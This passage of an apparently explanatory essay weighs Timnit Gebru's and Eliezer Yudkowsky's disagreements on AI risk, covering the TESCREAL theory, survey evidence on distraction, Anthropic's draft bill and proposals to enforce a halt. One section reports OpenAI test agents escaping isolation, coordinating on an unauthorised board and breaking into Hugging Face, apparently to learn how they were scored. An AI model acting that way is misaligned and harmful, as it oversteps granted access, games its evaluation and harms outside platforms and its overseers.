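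Brennan partly agrees, remarking in the same article that what Lutherans hate most is a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan now says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. If that is right, Andreessen does not share the assumption that the future will soon become very strange, so Torres's description fits him poorly.

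The objection weakens the theory as a guide to policy more than as a history of ideas. People can learn from the same books and mailing lists and still want opposite things. But a legislator can't tell from the label "TESCREAList" whether someone wants to build new data centers or destroy them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a related point as a joke. On a 2024 podcast, *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, he said that in about ten years in the field he had never met a cosmist, though he was apparently in cahoots with them. Cosmism, the *C* in TESCREAL, is the belief, associated with Ben Goertzel, that humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are tracing ideas, which people may hold without using the name. Altman, for example, has predicted a "merge" of humans and machines. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym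 of extropianism, so removing it would change the theory little.

Habryka also conceded that the label refers to a real group. He needs several names to describe his own circle, from rationalists to people who work on existential risk, and understands why outsiders want one word. He rejects this word because he thinks the people who coined it meant to attack and ridicule others.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who are not rationalists, attacked the TESCREAL theory from the left in June 2023. They wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whose "technoprogressive" transhumanists want democratic control over the technologies that enhance people. They called the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. "Conspiracy" overstates what Gebru and Torres claim, since they mostly point to public writings, shared members and shared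 funders, and their argument doesn't require a secret plan. The charge of incompatibility is more serious, because philosophies that contradict one another cannot all be pushing the AI industry towards one goal. Torres answers that TESCREAL resembles a religion, broad enough to hold a "clash of eschatologies", or rival beliefs about how the world ends. Religions do survive such disagreements, but the more rival beliefs Torres includes in TESCREAL, the less the label explains about what any believer will do.

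### Thought experiments and policy

Brennan also accuses Torres of treating thought experiments as plans. Torres objects, for example, to Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers often invent repugnant cases to find out where their principles and intuitions conflict. Nobody could actually put dust in that many eyes. Philosophers in the movement generally regard arguments from tiny probabilities of enormous stakes as paradoxes to solve, and people who fear AI mostly expect the danger to arrive within decades.

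Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, but few can say why they stopped where they did. Brennan thinks Torres has found little evidence of anyone following such an argument to its end. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, and doubted that he would have done it if the movement hadn't existed. Others thought he had the motives of an ordinary fraudster.

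This defence works for the dust specks but not for the Time essay, in which Yudkowsky was proposing a policy. Brennan therefore defends the airstrikes separately, arguing that nuclear powers have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, as NATO countries did when they armed Ukraine. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without threatening military force.

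That is a fair question for Torres, and Yudkowsky at least answered it. It has less force against Gebru, because a government could use fines to enforce her main demands, such as disclosure of training data and proper pay for data workers. The comparison with Ukraine also assumes that the danger is real, but superintelligence is a forecast, unlike the Russian army, which everyone could see. Brennan makes a similar point elsewhere in the essay, arguing that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, such as whether AI might drive people extinct within 30 years. But Brennan later writes that they disagree "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first explanation fits the Time essay better, since even people with no interest in utopia would want to know whether AI is about to kill them.

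Torres has an argument that does not depend on the odds of disaster. They told RNS that even if the race to AGI went as well as it could, humanity would end up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", because posthumans would replace people. Brennan finds it absurd to call Yudkowsky pro-extinction, describing him as one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have met. The two disagree about what counts as survival, since Brennan thinks that a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality could still be Brennan, and Torres does not. Gebru and Torres can reject the future that transhumanists want, but doing so gives them no reason to doubt Yudkowsky's warning that a superintelligence built now would kill everyone.

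### Polemic and ancestry

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told RNS that the TESCREAL theory "is highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. He said few academics engage seriously with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept is fairly new and that scholars increasingly use it. They said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist.

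Torres's reply addresses the tone but not the missing strands, which matter more. Companies also build AI for profit, an explanation Gebru and her co-authors gave themselves in their statement on the pause letter. Torres can show that ideology played some part. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and early backers of Anthropic had ties to effective altruism. This is good evidence about why some founders began, but weaker evidence about why investors have since put in so much more money.

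Another objection to the theory's account of ancestry is that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Philosophers call judging an idea by its origin the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who created much of modern statistics, and researchers use their methods to measure racial bias in AI systems. Likewise, the soundness of Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on whether he joined the extropians' mailing list.

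A claim's origins can still matter to someone who has to take it on trust. If a community would have come to believe in a godlike AI whether or not one was possible, because the belief gave its members a purpose, their confidence is poor evidence. Readers have to take much of the Time essay on trust, since Yudkowsky gives little of his supporting argument there. A reader who knows only the essay may therefore reasonably give his certainty less weight after learning how his beliefs arose. These origins matter less when researchers without that background, like Hinton and Bengio, develop similar fears, and they do not matter for any step of the argument that readers can check themselves.

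## The points of disagreement and the evidence on each

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on several of the claims Gebru and Yudkowsky disagree about. The evidence is strongest on whether talk of extinction distracts the public and on what AI systems can do, and weakest on whether governments could enforce a halt without a war.

### Attention to present harms

WIRED published an interview with Gebru in September 2026 under the headline *One of AI's Fiercest Critics Says All the Doom Talk Is "Meant to Distract Us"*. The next month she told the Chinese news outlet The Paper what she thought such talk was drawing attention away from, including the water that data centers use, the work that companies took from writers and artists, and the effect of addictive chatbots on children. 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) republished that interview under a headline warning companies not to use runaway models as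 an excuse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made much the same case and added the use of AI in war.

Yudkowsky does not discuss such harms in the Time essay. His argument implies that humanity can still deal with them if it survives. Others who take the risk of extinction seriously reply that people can worry about both at once.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had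 ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

People who had read about extinction rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

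In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.051, against 0.05). The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the earlier one may well have been due to chance. Still, the paper's title is more definite than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

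Gebru's complaint is mostly about institutions, which these experiments did not study. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly without trading one off against the other, but newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

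Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions and found the charge of distraction largely unsupported. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organisations that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort on cleaning biased training data. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

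Their evidence on lawmaking is also out of date. California has since passed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and by autumn 2026 members of Congress were working on federal bills on the same risks. A proper test would compare grants, regulators' staff and legislative time for each kind of risk before and after 2023, preferably across countries where warnings of extinction received different amounts of coverage. Until someone does that, Gebru's claim about the public looks weak, and her claim about legislatures and funders is unresolved.

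### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Gebru told Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026 that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves, so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to restrain it. Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. She described the event to The Paper as a performance.

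In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview, Gebru explained how a company could gain by frightening people. As she hears it, the coded message is that the "good guys" will bring utopia if they control the technology, and that anyone else will bring the apocalypse. A government that believes this will want to help the good guys and keep the technology from their rivals. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

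Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this strategy, because tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and an AI company that emphasizes such dangers invites regulation. But the tobacco comparison partly supports Gebru. A cigarette maker that admitted its products caused cancer would have faced lawsuits from smokers, whereas nobody can sue an AI company over an extinction that has not happened. An AI company may therefore find it safer to talk about a vast future danger than about a fault in a product it sells now.

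None of this applies directly to Yudkowsky, whose proposal would end the companies' main business. His warnings may still have helped them unintentionally, since warnings about AI can inspire people to found AI companies. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, says a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shows that Yudkowsky's work crucially shaped Amodei's worldview.

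A draft bill gives a way to test Gebru's suspicion. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Labs could pay the evaluators who check their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

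Gebru would have predicted much of this. A company that warns of catastrophe wrote rules that would rarely stop it from releasing anything, and discrimination, stolen work and underpaid labour would not be grounds for blocking a model. She had already questioned the independence of AI evaluators in her interview with The Paper, saying they often share funders, beliefs and friends with the companies.

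But some of the fiercest critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill were people who fear an AI catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill. He thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests had won. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was just as critical in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,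 reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company would revise the text.

The episode supports Gebru's distrust of the companies more than her account of how talk of doom helps them. Hashim could accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had spent years describing the danger and promising to put safety first. Critics could hold Anthropic to its own warnings, and within days it was promising changes. Better evidence will come when Congress votes on a bill that would cost the companies a lot of money, and when a court has to decide whether a company can blame its model for the damage.

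### Capability and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

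Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI had trained models to exploit security flaws, and that the models did so when tested. If OpenAI had isolated them properly, she said, they would never have had that access to the internet. She found it absurd to describe this as a superpowerful AI getting out of control, because it showed that the company lacked basic safety practices. California makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

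Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument will notice that OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but hundreds of them apparently focused more on how it would grade them. To find out, they worked together and gained access that nobody had given them. This resembles instrumental convergence. On this reading, it is little comfort that the agents behaved as trained, because Yudkowsky's complaint is that developers do not know what their training will produce.

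The two readings are compatible, since OpenAI's isolation failed and the agents also did something their developers had not intended. Gebru and Yudkowsky disagree about future systems. She thinks competent engineers can contain them, while he thinks containment will fail once a system is much cleverer than the engineers. Gebru wants experienced cybersecurity experts, rather than METR, to examine the companies' practices. Those experts could repeat the test with proper isolation on each new generation of models. If the isolation kept holding as the models improved, that would support Gebru's view, though no test on a weaker system could fully answer Yudkowsky's argument.

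Gebru also maintains that large language models are still stochastic parrots. She told The Paper that companies have added a great deal to early models such as GPT-3, but that the underlying mechanism has not changed and a chatbot does not understand its output even when it happens to be true. She cited American press reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer noticed that an AI had written the report on it and that the report was wrong. In this example, people's trust in a weak system could start a war without any superintelligence.

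Gebru gives no credence to what people from the AI companies say about their models' abilities, because she thinks researchers should publish their data and code so that others can check them. Some recent evidence meets that standard. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. A system that helps prove a previously unproved theorem is doing more than repeating its training text, whether or not it understands anything.

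The same generation of models is still unreliable, as Gebru says. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That is far too low for a military intelligence report, and a hospital also needs a system that works every time. Such errors are less reassuring about attacks, because hundreds of agents trying to break into a computer need only one success.

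Yudkowsky does not claim that present models can kill everyone. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, supports him and Gebru in different ways. METR's best guess was that, as of July, the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims was low, but mainly because their abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Gebru can take that as confirmation that the systems are not machine gods. Yudkowsky can reply that this reassurance lasts only until the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out the danger, which is some evidence against Gebru's suspicion that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it.

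In The Paper, Gebru also said that the founder of the rationalist community had predicted a singularity in 2025, and that everyone had come through the year unharmed. If he made that prediction, his forecasts of dates deserve less trust. But the Time essay gives no date, and getting a date wrong wouldn't show that he is wrong about what AI will do. She added that when she asks how AI would kill everyone, the scenarios make sense only if the laws of physics do not exist. That is too strong for the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario, because laboratories already make DNA to order. The later steps are speculative, and neither side has a way to test them.

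### Enforcing a halt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the essay's argument at greater length. The book's proposals are similar to the essay's but in places more specific. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more powerful AI methods, and they still want governments to be ready to destroy a forbidden data center if diplomacy fails.

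The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI turns this into rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which is well below common estimates of what GPT-4 used. Inspectors would track chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues think the rules would have been technically sufficient when written, but concede that better methods could weaken them and that the political will does not yet exist.

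Such a coalition would provide the broad support that the case for an airstrike depends on, and a strike would then probably target a weaker state. But either power might prefer to keep racing. When Trump announced the voluntary standards, he said "we're going to keep our lead" in AI (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

Past arms control offers limited guidance. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power, and very few companies can make the best chips. But a better training method may leave no trace outside one company's computers, while a nuclear test can be detected from the other side of the world. The great powers also signed most of their nuclear treaties after they had built large arsenals, whereas MIRI asks them to stop before anyone has built superhuman AI. Governments could test whether inspectors can find a deliberately hidden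 cluster and measure how much progress researchers can make on small clusters, but they cannot test how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an airstrike on a data center.

Gebru does not seem to have responded to the book or the draft treaty. Her interviews from autumn 2026 suggest that she would reject their premise, since she thinks the existential risk is imaginary. She also repeated to The Paper her objection to the pause letter, that people who talk of slowing down assume there is only one path, and said she would rather ask what else people could build.

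### Where they agree

Gebru and Yudkowsky both want companies to stop trying to build AGI, and neither trusts the companies to police themselves. Gebru supports taking time for thorough testing, but when a company proposes a slowdown, she asks whether it means the same thing by "slowdown" as she does.

Yudkowsky's proposed ban would still allow most of the systems Gebru admires. She told Scientific American in June 2026 that she was inspired by Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds language-revival tools on a small budget. Projects that small should fall far below the limits in MIRI's draft.

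Gebru and Yudkowsky also disagree about efficiency. Gebru found it encouraging that the Chinese company DeepSeek had managed with older hardware, although it still trained large models on vast amounts of data. She hopes that small organisations around the world will be able to build their own models for particular tasks. Yudkowsky thinks every such gain in efficiency also puts a dangerous training run within reach of more people.
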